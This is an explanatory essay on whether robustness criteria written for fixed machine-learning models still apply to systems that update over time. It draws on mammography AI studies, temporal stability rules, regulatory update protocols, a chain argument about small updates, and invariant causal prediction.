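# Robustness of AI systems that change over time: does a criterion written for a fixed model still hold?

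## What does it mean to call a fixed model robust?

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep performing acceptably when conditions differ from those in which its developers trained and tested it. Such differences are normal, as when hospitals buy new scanners, snow covers road signs, or attackers doctor images. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), a study of the software developers use to test robustness, treats a trained model as robust if its performance stays within a tolerance when its inputs change in stated ways.

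Calling a model "trained" assumes that it is finished and will not change. Many deployed systems do change, because their developers update them and some adjust themselves to new data. Whether the usual robustness criteria are still meaningful for these systems depends on what the criteria assume, which is easiest to see with a fixed model.

### A model and its risk

Take a model that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening. Its input x is a mammogram, and the correct answer y is "cancer" or "no cancer". The model is a function f(x; θ), where θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss L measures the error on one case; the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A data distribution P describes how often each pair of image and answer turns up. The model's risk is its average loss over that distribution:

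R(θ, P) = E[ L(f(x; θ), y) ], for pairs (x, y) from P.

With the simple loss, the risk is the error rate. Developers don't have access to P, so they minimise the average loss on a sample and estimate the risk on held-out data. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) state in *Machine Learning Robustness* that this requires the training cases and the later ones to come independently from the same distribution. A good test result is therefore evidence only about how the model performs on cases drawn from P.

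Google's mammography system is a real example of such a model. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study by Google and British partners, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the system on images of 115,973 women screened by five National Health Service screening services in 2015 and 2016. In 2023 they ran it at 12 sites in London, where it did not influence care. The system gives each case a score, and a threshold determines whether it advises recalling the woman for further tests.

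### How the data can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is given in use. The joint distribution can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x) = P(y)P(x | y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains that the common names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct answer for a given input, P(y | x), does not. The standard example in medical imaging is a new scanner, which changes the image but not the anatomy. Among women imaged on Hologic machines, Google's model recalled 6.3% on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% on the newer Selenia Dimensions. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) classifies scanner changes as covariate shift, whereas *Causality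 matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls them acquisition shift.

Label shift is a change in P(y), the share of each answer, while P(x | y) stays the same. It can make a model's results worse even if the model treats every type of case as before. In the British test data, 1.7% of women had cancer. The model flagged 54.1% of those cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 94.3% of the other women (its specificity), so about 14 in 100 of the women it flagged had cancer. If the share of women with cancer halved while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, that figure would fall below 8 in 100.

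Concept shift changes P(y | x), so the correct answer for the same image changes. Dombrowski and colleagues mention a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia after it. The mammography study contains a purer case, though it does not describe it as a shift. If "cancer" covers every cancer found within 39 months of the screen, the model's sensitivity is 0.541. If it covers only the cancers detected in the screening round itself, sensitivity is 0.913. The images and the weights are the same in both calculations, and only the definition of a correct answer differs. A fixed model cannot adapt to such a change by itself. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that concept shift calls for a later phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples.

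The names are less tidy in practice. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) adds conditional shift to the list. This is a change in P(x | y), which corresponds roughly to a disease that starts to look different. Several shifts can also happen at once. A shift that continues over time is usually called drift.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

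"Robust" by itself is an unfinished predicate, like "taller". Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, supply the missing parts. There is a robustness target T, the thing that should stay stable, and a robustness modifier M, the thing that changes. The domain D is the set of changes to M that count. The tolerance α is how far T may move. The target is robust to the modifier if

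d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d is some measure of distance between values of the target. The notation do(M) = m comes from the study of causation and means that someone sets M to m, as opposed to merely finding it there.

In the mammography case, the target is the recall rate, the modifier is the scanner, and the domain is the two Hologic machines. The observed gap is 4.6 percentage points, so the model seems to fail if the tolerance is two points, a figure invented for illustration. But the do-operator in the criterion means changing only the scanner, and the two machines imaged different women, so some of the gap may come from differences between the women. A strict test would image the same women on both machines.

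Much depends on the choice of target. When the model went live in 2023, it recalled 11.3% of women at one London service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. These rates were above what the team had aimed for, and after about two weeks it reset the threshold. Yet the area under the curve, or AUC, was 0.98, just as on the old data. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case. It depends only on the ranking of cases, so if every score drifts upwards together, AUC does not move at all and the recall rate climbs. The same model under the same shift was robust in its AUC and not in its recall rate. (The AUC result is also the weaker of the two, since the deployment included only 73 cancers that screening detected.)

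Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, make the same demand: a claim of robustness should state what is robust and what it is robust to. They report that the existing international standard for neural networks refers to maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this is impossible, because every model does badly on some distributions. Freiesleben and Grote therefore let the application determine the domain and the tolerance, so a clinical tool gets a smaller tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent publishers. Within the domain, however, every case counts equally, so a model fails the criterion if its performance drops too far under even one improbable scanner setting.

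If robustness is measured as change from a starting point, a uniformly bad model passes. Freiesleben and Grote accept this and answer that a robustness analysis is only worth doing once the model performs well under training conditions. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by capping the cost itself, so that a system is robust if its cost stays below a threshold t for every value in an uncertainty set. For a fixed model, one can translate between the two criteria by setting t to the starting cost plus α, because the starting cost is constant. Once the model changes, the starting cost is no longer constant, and a version of the criterion that includes time has to account for this.

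*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that the common practice of measuring robustness by accuracy lacks a theoretical justification. This objection applies to accuracy as a target, not to the four-part definition, which leaves the target open. But the definition also doesn't help in choosing a better target.

### Two technical criteria

Most technical work uses narrower criteria, and two of them cover a good deal of it. One concerns a single input. The model is robust at x if

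f(x′; θ) = f(x; θ) for every x′ closer to x than ε.

Here the target is the predicted label, the modifier is the input, the domain is the ball of radius ε around x, and the tolerance is zero. For a mammogram, the ball might contain every image whose pixel values differ from the original by less than some small total amount. This is the usual way to state resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input meant to change the model's answer. Researchers can prove statements of this kind for a particular network. The criterion does not include the correct answer y, so a model that misses a tumour in every image in the ball still satisfies it.

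Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that a useful classifier cannot meet this requirement at every input. Suppose that any realistic mammogram can be turned into any other through a continuous series of realistic images. Suppose also that whenever the model answers "cancer", it gives the same answer to every image within ε. If we move from an image it labels "cancer" towards one it labels differently, in steps shorter than ε, the label stays the same at each step. The last image must then also be labelled "cancer", which contradicts the assumption that its label was different. The model must therefore give every image the same answer. A useful classifier has a boundary where its answer changes, so some inputs near the boundary are within ε of inputs that get a different answer.

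One way to avoid the collapse is to let the radius vary. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, call a classification robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point, however small. But that neighbourhood may be smaller than any change a real scanner would make, and Hornischer judges varying radii too weak for a similar reason. He sees more promise in a probabilistic version. In practice, one can also apply the fixed radius to selected inputs and accept that some will fail.

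The other criterion concerns whole distributions. Given a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet, it requires

R(θ, Q) ≤ τ for every Q in 𝒬,

or in other words that the worst-case risk over 𝒬 is at most τ. The target is now the risk, the modifier is the deployment distribution, and the domain is 𝒬. If τ is the risk on the reference distribution plus α, this is the four-part definition again, except that it counts only deterioration. (A distance, taken literally, would also fail a model for improving too much.)

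The worst case matters because an average can hide it. Google's model recalled 6.5% of women overall in the older data but 10.9% on the newer Hologic machine, which contributed only 4,692 of the examinations. A clinic that used only that machine would get the higher rate. If 𝒬 contains one distribution per scanner, checking each of them also covers every clinic with a mixture of those scanners, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the separate risks and cannot exceed the largest. The guarantee does not cover scanners left out of 𝒬.

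### What stays fixed, and three ways it can change

Both technical criteria contain a single θ, so the same model receives the original input and the altered one. Both also need a reference, either a particular input x or a distribution P₀ on which someone has measured normal performance. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it is standard practice in robustness evaluation to assume a fully trained and tested system with known performance under standard conditions.

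The third fixed thing is the correct labelling, because the ε-criterion makes sense only if the right answer is the same across the ball. Work on distributions often assumes that the labelling is fixed. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), for example, takes distribution shift to mean covariate shift, with P(y | x) equal in both settings. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so a model whose predictions stay the same starts to be wrong.

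The four-part definition is more permissive than the criteria. Freiesleben and Grote allow almost anything upstream of the target to serve as the modifier, and Hornischer points out that one can treat the weights and the input together as the thing that varies. The definition therefore allows θ to change. But it compares each alternative with one initial state and does not cover a sequence in which each system is the starting point for the next. The effect of this omission depends on which part of the arrangement changes.

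**The environment changes and the model does not.** The London deployment began this way, with a threshold based on 2016 data applied to patients in 2023. The team later reset the threshold. If the threshold counts as part of the model, then the team ran two models, one before the reset and one after.

**The model changes while the environment stays the same.** Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography model, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. For the 737 cancers found at screening, AUC rose from 0.949 to 0.976, but 11 of these cancers lost the top risk score while 58 gained it. Among 200 cancers found between screenings, the number with the top score went from 90 to 89, with 24 losing it and 23 gaining it. The update easily meets a criterion about average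 performance but fails one that requires individual predictions to stay the same. Updates can also be ongoing, as in continual learning, where developers train one model on a sequence of tasks or data sets, usually without full access to the earlier ones.

A deployed model and its environment can change each other. The environment alters the model through test-time adaptation, which updates the model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. The model alters the environment when people act on its predictions. In the British data, Google's model flagged 25.1% of the cancers that doctors found only at the next screening, three years later. Had clinicians acted on those flags and confirmed the cancers, the next round would have contained fewer of them, and a model retrained on that round would have learned from data that its predecessor had shaped. Freiesleben and Grote note that such loops can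 have equilibria, where performance is high and the predictions cause no further shift, but only under very demanding conditions.

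## How can the criterion be restated when time enters?

Feedback between a model and its environment creates a problem for the four-part definition of robustness even before anyone has chosen a tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote describe machine learning as a pipeline that runs from framing the task through data collection and training to deployment. The modifier has to come before the target in this pipeline, because otherwise changing the modifier could not affect the target. Feedback removes this order. In their example, a hospital uses a COVID-19 model to help decide whom to treat first, and people who distrust algorithms may stay away. If the hospital then retrains the model on the remaining patients, the model and the patient population each come before the other in the pipeline.

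### Unrolling the loop

Adding dates removes the circle. March's model affects who comes in April, and April's patients affect the model that the hospital uses in May. Let θₜ be the weights in period t and Pₜ the data distribution in that period. Leaving chance aside,

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Pₜ) and Pₜ₊₁ = G(Pₜ, θₜ),

where U is the update procedure and G describes how the environment develops, partly by itself and partly in response to the model. (If nobody updates the model, U simply returns the same weights.) The risk in period t is R(θₜ, Pₜ). Everything that influences it comes earlier or in the same period, so the definition applies again.

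When time enters, the modifier becomes a sequence of changes, and the domain becomes a set of such sequences. A shift that takes two years and one that happens overnight are different members of the domain, even if both end with the same distribution. A system that learns may cope with the slow shift but not the sudden one.

The criterion also has to specify whether do(M) = m fixes the distribution in one period or in every period. If a tester sets it only in period 5, the feedback resumes in period 6. Fixing it in every period cuts the link from the model to its future data. Developers do this whenever they test an updating model on a recorded data stream. Such a test can show how well the model learns, but it can't show what the feedback loop does, because the patients in last year's data can't respond to the model by staying at home.

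### Five criteria that disagree

Let the target be accuracy, in percentage points. A₀ is the accuracy when the system goes into service, and Aₜ is the accuracy in period t of whichever version is then in use. With a tolerance α, there are at least five ways to say that accuracy stays stable over periods 1 to n:

- The anchored rule compares each period with the start: A₀ − Aₜ ≤ α for every t.
- The step rule compares each period with the one before: Aₜ₋₁ − Aₜ ≤ α for every t.
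- The average rule compares the start with the mean of the whole run: A₀ − (A₁ + … + Aₙ)/n ≤ α.
- The tracking rule compares each period with the best accuracy attainable in it, A*ₜ: A*ₜ − Aₜ ≤ α for every t.
- The recovery rule allows accuracy to fall more than α below A₀, provided that it is back within α after at most r periods and then stays there for at least h.

The table applies the rules to four invented histories, all starting at 90. The step rule has a tolerance of three points, and the others have five. The recovery rule allows two periods for the return and then requires three good periods.

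| History | Anchored | Step | Average | Tracking | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88, 86, 84; best attainable stays at 90 | fails | passes | passes | fails | undecided |
| Ten periods at 90, except the fifth at 60; best attainable stays at 90 | fails | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| 80, 80, 80; best attainable falls from 92 to 82 | fails | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| 90, 90, 90; best attainable rises from 90 to 98 | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |

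No two columns match. The average rule passes the system that collapsed for one period because its mean is 87, only three points below the start, but that average doesn't help anyone who depended on the system in the fifth period, when it collapsed. The recovery rule gives no verdict on the slow decline, because that system leaves the five-point band only in its last period and later results would be needed to show whether it recovers.

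Slow decline matters most for systems with frequent updates. A loss of 0.5 points a week is well within the limit of a three-point step rule, but it adds up to 26 points in a year. In general, n steps that each lose at most α allow a total loss of nα. A step rule alone would need a weekly tolerance of 5/52, or just under a tenth of a point, to keep a system within five points of its start through 52 weekly updates. On a test set of 1,000 cases, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of almost a full point, so a weekly test of that size would not detect the small losses that add up to a failure. Running the old and new versions on the same cases reduces the noise, but the required precision still grows with the number of updates.

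The tracking rule exists because conditions can get harder. In *Algorithmic Robustness*, Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) observe that a change in the task or environment can lower the performance of even a theoretically optimal system. They conclude that robustness is relative, so we can only call a system more or less robust than its alternatives. This is a good reason to measure a system against the best attainable performance, but it doesn't justify using that as the only measure. If fog makes every self-driving car dangerous, the least dangerous one passes the tracking rule but still shouldn't be driven.

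The best attainable accuracy is also unknown. A developer can train a fresh model on current data and use its accuracy as a stand-in, but a better model may exist, so the measured gap is too small if anything. A system that fails this test really has fallen behind, whereas one that passes may have fallen behind too. (Summed over time and expressed as loss, the gap is called dynamic regret, and there are theorems that bound it when drift is limited.)

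### The choice of reference version

In medical software, the choice between the anchored rule and the step rule is practical. By 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. That year it proposed letting manufacturers update their algorithms under a protocol agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several such protocols in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They counted a new version as acceptable if, compared with a reference version, its sensitivity and specificity were each at most 0.05 lower and at least one was higher. The reference is the first approved version under the protocol called Baseline and the currently approved version under the one called Reset.

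In one simulation, every proposed version lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, and the measures switched roles with each update. Each version was acceptable relative to its predecessor, but both measures were 0.0125 below their starting values after two updates and 0.05 below after eight. Reset consistently led to a final model that was significantly worse than the first on both measures. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each drug in a series can be "not much worse" than the one before it while the last is much worse than the first.

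Baseline performed about as badly as approving every proposal in a different simulation, where the proposals improved for fifteen periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. This was probably because the early gains were so large that even a much-deteriorated model still compared well with the first version. Reset had the highest average performance in this simulation, partly because it applied a less demanding statistical test than the more careful protocols.

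Comparing each new version only with the original protects the original level of performance but not later gains, and comparing it only with the previous version protects neither for long. Feng and colleagues instead compare each candidate with every version approved so far. For a single measure, performance may then never fall more than the tolerance below its highest level to date. This protocol kept bio-creep under control in the simulations. For cases where occasional drops are tolerable, they also offer a more lenient protocol that limits the ratio of bad approvals to "benchmarks", which are versions that clearly beat the previous benchmark. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easier, but a manufacturer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable relative to the other.

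Their comparison also differs from the anchored rule because it runs both the old and new versions on the current population, whereas A₀ − Aₜ compares today's score with a past one. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 90 to 80, but the original version would score only 75 on today's data. The system has lost ten points since the original measurement, but it scores five points higher than the original version would today. The first comparison helps judge whether patients are as safe as before, and the second helps judge whether the updates were a good idea. A criterion for a time-varying system has to specify which baseline it uses.

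The statistical guarantees depend on a constant population. If the data change but the ranking of versions does not, Feng and colleagues can repair the tests. If the ranking itself keeps changing, they consider it difficult even to define an error, because an approval that looks bad next month may look very good the month after. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) takes up this problem. Its introduction notes that existing safeguards against bio-creep control the error rate only if the data are independent and identically distributed over the entire period, which they are not in a drifting environment.

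### How often to look, and how soon to recover

Whether a model appears to meet a criterion "at every moment" depends on how often someone tests it. Researchers in continual learning usually test a model after it finishes each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, trained image classifiers on one task after another and tested them after every update. In one experiment, the model learned 100 kinds of image in 20 tasks, using a method that stores a small sample of old images and mixes them into later training. The standard measure, average accuracy over all tasks at the end, was 32.9%. A worst-case measure, which combines current accuracy on the newest task with the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the model learned it, was 4.1%. When they tested only every thousand updates, the worst-case figure was 7.1%, because the tests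 missed some of the deepest drops.

The worst-case figure somewhat overstates the problem, because different tasks may reach their lowest points at different times and the whole system may never have been that bad at once. But performance on earlier tasks does drop, and it tends to do so just after a new task begins, then partly recover. De Lange and colleagues call this the stability gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which the gap appears even when the model trains on all the old data together with the new, so keeping more old data will not remove it.

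A system like this can fail the anchored rule at nearly every change of task and still pass the recovery rule. Developers can keep users from encountering the bad versions by updating a copy and putting it into service only once it has recovered. This doesn't protect users of a system that learns while in use.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the recovery rule an exact form. Their example is a self-driving car that should stay in its lane. Requiring it to do so always is too strict, since other traffic may force it out occasionally, but it should return soon and then stay. They write this in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that vary over time. If φ is the statement "the car is in its lane", r the deadline and h the required duration, the formula is

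¬φ U[0, r] G[0, h) φ.

The formula is true if φ stays false until a stretch of h steps begins throughout which φ is true, and that stretch begins at most r steps from now. A simpler formula would require only that some such stretch begins within r steps. A car that returned to its lane, left it and returned again could satisfy that one, but Chen and colleagues judge the car by its first return.

They also give the result two scores, one for how far ahead of the deadline the system recovered and one for how much longer than required the recovery lasted. If one system scores (2, 5) and another (3, 3), neither counts as more resilient unless someone decides whether speed or durability matters more.

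For a system in long service, the rule should cover every violation, not just one. Chen and colleagues suggest requiring the formula at every moment of an interval. Taken literally, this is too strong. When φ is already true, the formula requires it to stay true for the next h steps. If h is at least two, φ is still true at the next moment, where the formula applies again, and so on to the end of the interval, so a car that is in its lane would never be allowed to leave it during that time. The recovery rule stated earlier avoids this because it applies only when a violation begins.

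### Hornischer's chain

The argument about the car is a special case of a more general one. Hornischer's proof that a useful classifier cannot be robust at every mammogram within a fixed distance extends beyond images and distances, because it requires only a set of states, a similarity relation between them, and a property φ. The property is robust if every state similar to one with φ also has φ. A robust φ passes from each state to the next along any chain of similar states, so two states connected by such a chain either both have φ or both lack it.

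If the states are not all connected, they fall into clusters. A robust property can be true in one cluster and false in another, but it can't change within a cluster.

Hornischer's main theorem no longer assumes connectedness or any particular definition of robustness. It starts from four principles. First, if a model robustly shows a behaviour, then it shows that behaviour. Second, trustworthy behaviour is robust. Third, if a trustworthy behaviour is sometimes absent, it is robustly absent somewhere. For example, a classifier that recognises handwritten sevens robustly finds no seven in a plain black image. Fourth, if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the fact that nobody can trick the model into it by slightly changing the input. Hornischer shows that these principles together make trustworthy behaviour trivial, meaning that if it occurs at one nearby state, it occurs at all of them.

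The proof adapts the logician Frederic Fitch's 1963 argument that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. Consider a state at which the model lacks φ but a slight change would give it φ. By the fourth principle, it is trustworthy that such states do not occur, so by the third, if one does occur, there must be a state at which this combination is itself robust. At that state the model would both robustly lack φ and not robustly lack φ, which is a contradiction. So no such state exists, and φ has no boundary.

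Whether the trivial result follows depends on what "robust" means, and Hornischer compares three readings. On the uniform reading, with one fixed distance for all states, all four principles are true and the result follows. On the non-uniform reading, where the safe distance varies from state to state, the chain fails because its steps can keep getting shorter and may never reach the far end. Hornischer finds this reading too weak because typical neural networks compute continuous functions. If such a network answers "stop sign" whenever its score exceeds 0.9, every image with that answer has a small neighbourhood of images that get the same answer, so the network would count as robust however it was trained.

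On the probabilistic reading, φ is robust at a state if a state drawn at random from its surroundings has φ with probability above some threshold, say two thirds. This reading also avoids the trivial result, and a model does not satisfy it automatically. However, it gives up the third principle, and Hornischer leaves open whether it is satisfactory.

### From inputs to updates

Hornischer remarks that if states include the model's weights, robustness could require similar weights to produce the same behaviour. The following argument about a sequence of updates is an inference from his theorem. Let the states be all possible settings of the weights, and call two settings similar if the distance between them is less than δ. Let φ be the property "accuracy on a fixed distribution is at least 85%". Some settings have φ and others, such as random ones, do not. A straight line connects any two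 settings and can be divided into updates smaller than δ. On a line from a setting with φ to one without it, at least one of these updates must turn a version with φ into a version without it, however small δ is. So nobody can guarantee that small updates preserve φ for every version that has it.

Using a different measure of distance does not help. Suppose an update counts as small if it changes at most 1% of the model's answers. One such update can lower accuracy by at most one point, but twenty can lower it by twenty. This is the step rule again, and the chain argument explains why these losses can add up. The step rule is easy to satisfy because it does not preserve a threshold. It allows a fall from 85 to 82, then from 82 to 79. A rule requiring every small update to an acceptable version to produce another acceptable version would be impossible to satisfy.

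A guarantee can hold if one ties it to a region. Choose a set K of weight settings that all have φ, and accept an update only if the new version is still in K. Versions near the edge of K have neighbours outside it, but the check rejects updates that lead there. The simplest region is a ball around the original weights θ₀, so that the condition is

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ ρ for every t,

which is the anchored rule applied to weights instead of accuracy. Whether anyone can prove that a whole ball of weights has the desired property is a separate matter, and for some networks people have.

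Inside such a region, the size of the steps determines how long the guarantee lasts without further checks. If every setting within distance 1 of the start has φ and each update moves the weights by less than 0.01, the first hundred updates preserve φ whatever their direction. After that, someone has to check where the weights are.

The other two readings also look different when the states are versions. On the non-uniform reading, a version with a safe distance of 1 could receive infinitely many updates of size ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on without their total ever reaching 1, but by the tenth update it would hardly be learning. For the probabilistic reading, Hornischer gives a two-state example. At the state that has the property, a draw lands on that same state with probability ¾, which is above his threshold of two thirds, so the property counts as robust there. He means these probabilities to express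 similarity. If we instead read them as the chance of keeping the property through one update, the chance of keeping it through ten is (¾)¹⁰, or about 6%. Even at 99% per update, the chance of keeping it through a year of daily updates is below 3%.

### How far the assumptions hold

Hornischer says the idea that realistic images are connected is only somewhat plausible intuitively. The assumption looks safer for weights, because any list of numbers of the right length is a possible model, whether or not it is a sensible one. Computers store rounded numbers, but the chain still works as long as δ is larger than the gaps between them.

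Probably not all these settings matter, because an actual training procedure, run on actual data, reaches only some of them. If every version it can reach has φ, those versions behave like one of Hornischer's clusters, and φ survives every update without contradiction. A path from a good version to a bad one is a danger only if the procedure can follow it in that direction. A developer could therefore try to show that this particular procedure never goes from a version with φ to one without it. That would be a valid guarantee, but it would concern the procedure and its data rather than the size of the steps.

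The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that a harmful small update exists, not that training will produce it, and training is usually meant to lower the loss. This is less reassuring when an attacker supplies the data, because an attacker deliberately looks for the worst case. De Lange and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the data stream could exploit sudden shifts to cause a large temporary drop in performance.

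The assumption most likely to fail is that the distribution stays fixed. If φ means 85% accuracy on current data, drift changes which weights have φ. A version can then lose φ even if its weights stay the same, and a region K checked last year may now contain versions without φ. The states therefore have to be pairs (θ, P) of weights and a distribution, and the region has to limit the environment as well as the weights. Hornischer's framework allows this. For example, he suggests treating one state as similar to another if its distribution is the one that results from using the model for a while. A chain of similar states then runs forward in time, following the feedback loop between the model's use and its data.

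### Invariant, responsive and adaptive systems

A system can cope with change without changing its weights. Jensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of robustness, which a single system can combine, and illustrate them with a self-driving vehicle. An invariant vehicle drives the same way whatever the light, temperature or state of the road. A responsive vehicle slows down when snow or dust covers the road but retains nothing between trips, so it will do exactly the same the next time those conditions occur. An adaptive vehicle learns from experience how dust affects its braking and drives differently afterwards.

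The chain of updates is a problem only for the adaptive vehicle. The weights of the invariant and responsive vehicles don't change, so a criterion for a fixed model still applies to them if its domain includes the conditions they will meet. A tester can tell responsive from adaptive behaviour by presenting the same conditions twice, with other experience in between. But the answer depends on what counts as part of the system. In London, a team reset the threshold of Google's mammography software, so the system was adaptive only if it included the team.

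Other things being equal, Jensen and colleagues prefer invariant systems because these need no time to adapt. Under the recovery rule, an invariant system that works has a recovery time of zero, while an adaptive one may spend some time outside its tolerance before it recovers. This preference assumes that the system is invariant in the right target. Jensen and colleagues recommend a vehicle that drives the same on ice as on dry asphalt when the measure is delivery time. Such a vehicle may well keep its delivery times stable, but its accident rate may still rise on ice.

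In return, they expect responsive and adaptive systems to sustain performance over a wider range of changes. Adaptation has a drawback when earlier conditions return, because some learning systems lose old skills as they acquire new ones. After a long summer, an adaptive car may have to relearn how to drive in snow, while a responsive one slows down as it did the winter before.

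## What should stay the same when the world changes?

Delivery times and accident rates both measure performance, which is only one of at least five things that could be required to stay the same in a system that changes over time. The others are the weights, the predictions, the relation between the inputs and the correct answer, and compliance with a specification. They are easy to confuse because all five stay the same when a frozen model runs in an unchanging world.

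### Five candidates that conflict

Suppose a clinic uses a model that diagnoses a virus in anyone who has lost their sense of smell. Half of the people tested are infected. Of the infected, 80% have lost their sense of smell and 10% have a sore throat. Each symptom occurs in 10% of the uninfected. Then a new strain arrives, and 10% of the infected lose their sense of smell while 80% have a sore throat. The clinic can leave the model alone or retrain it to look for sore throats. These invented numbers give the following result.

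| Candidate | Model left alone | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | same | different |
| Prediction for given symptoms | same | different |
| Relation between symptoms and infection | different | different |
| Accuracy | falls from 85% to 50% | stays at 85% |
| Specification: "miss at most 20% of infections" | violated (misses 90%) | satisfied |

The frozen model's predictions are perfectly stable but no more accurate than a coin flip. The clinic can keep the accuracy only by letting the predictions change.

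A model's weights and predictions can change independently. If a developer swaps two units in a layer of a neural network along with their connections, the list of weights changes but the network still gives the same answers. A chatbot with a memory can change its answers while its weights stay the same.

A specification can constrain a model's predictions or its performance. If the rule is that a patient's postcode must not affect the answer, a frozen model that satisfies it today will always satisfy it, because its predictions don't change. The rule about missed infections constrains performance, which also depends on the virus, so the same model can comply one month and violate the rule the next.

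Requiring a predictor's error to stay constant across settings can mean giving up the input whose relation to the outcome is stable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a linear case in which one input is a cause of the outcome and the other is an effect of it, with random noise at each step. If only the noise in the effect varies between settings, the best predictor with a constant error uses the cause. If only the noise in the outcome varies, it uses the effect, because the error in predicting from the cause is the noise that varies. If both vary, no linear predictor has a constant error. In all three cases, the average outcome for a given value of the cause stays the same.

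### Testing a relation for invariance

The relation between symptoms and infection is a fact about the world, so a developer can't hold it still. But a developer can look for inputs whose relation to the outcome doesn't change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this search into a statistical procedure. Their data come from several environments, such as different experiments or hospitals. A set S of inputs is invariant if the same equation describes the outcome in every environment e:

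Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ + εᵉ,

where the coefficients γ are zero for inputs outside S, and the noise εᵉ is independent of the inputs in S and has the same distribution everywhere. The inputs themselves may change in any way.

In a linear causal model, the direct causes of Y form an invariant set as long as nothing interferes with Y itself. Changing a variable other than Y can alter how often the causes take particular values, but not how Y depends on them. If we use only some of the direct causes, or use indirect causes instead, the relation may change.

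For every set S of inputs, the procedure tests the null hypothesis that S is invariant. It keeps only the inputs that appear in every set it fails to reject. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every input the procedure keeps belongs to the true set. This is because the true set is one of the sets tested, and if it isn't rejected, any input that appears in all the remaining sets must be in it. In one example from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies more when researchers have knocked out other genes, so the test rejects the empty set. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so the test does not reject the set containing just that gene.

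A system in use usually produces one long record with no labels marking where one environment ends and the next begins. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, therefore replace environments with time. Their null hypothesis for a set S is that one linear equation, with the same coefficients and the same Gaussian noise, holds at every moment of the record. To test it, they fit a single regression to all the data, take the residuals (the differences between the actual and fitted outcomes) and rescale them to a fixed total length. If the hypothesis is true, the distribution of the rescaled residuals does not depend on the unknown coefficients or noise level, so they can simulate it by putting random noise through the same calculation. The test rejects S if a chosen statistic is more extreme for the real residuals than for all but a fraction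 α of the simulated ones.

The choice of statistic affects what the test can detect but not its rate of false alarms. In one of their examples, Y equals X plus noise for the first 100 observations and −X plus noise for the next 100. A regression on all 200 observations gives a coefficient of about zero, and its residuals, plotted against time, look the same in both halves. Only a regression of the residuals on X within each half shows the change, with a slope of 1 in the first half and −1 in the second. A monitor that tracks only the size of a model's errors over time could miss a complete reversal in the same way.

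When its assumptions fail, the method tends to return the empty set. This happens if something acts directly on Y, because every set should then fail. It also happens if nothing has changed, because the empty set then passes. An empty result is safe for a scientist who wants to avoid false causal claims, but it gives a developer no model. The assumptions also exclude cycles that run through the target, as when a prediction changes the outcome and the outcome then changes later inputs, unless the steps can be separated in time.

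An invariant set need not consist only of causes, either. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give an example where a set that includes a non-cause passes the invariance test and still predicts well after a further change of the same kind. Including the non-cause is harmless for prediction as long as later changes are also of that kind. They stress that a model is invariant only with respect to certain changes, so a claim of invariance, like a claim of robustness, is incomplete without a stated domain.

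### A coefficient that drifts

Suppose now that the relation itself changes, but only partly. Let

Y = X₁ + b·X₂ + noise,

where X₁ and X₂ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and b falls steadily from 1 to −1. Invariant causal prediction finds nothing to keep. The set {X₁, X₂} fails because the coefficient of X₂ changes. The set {X₁} fails as well, because a model that ignores X₂ has to treat b·X₂ as noise, and the variance of that noise is b². Yet the effect of X₁ never changes.

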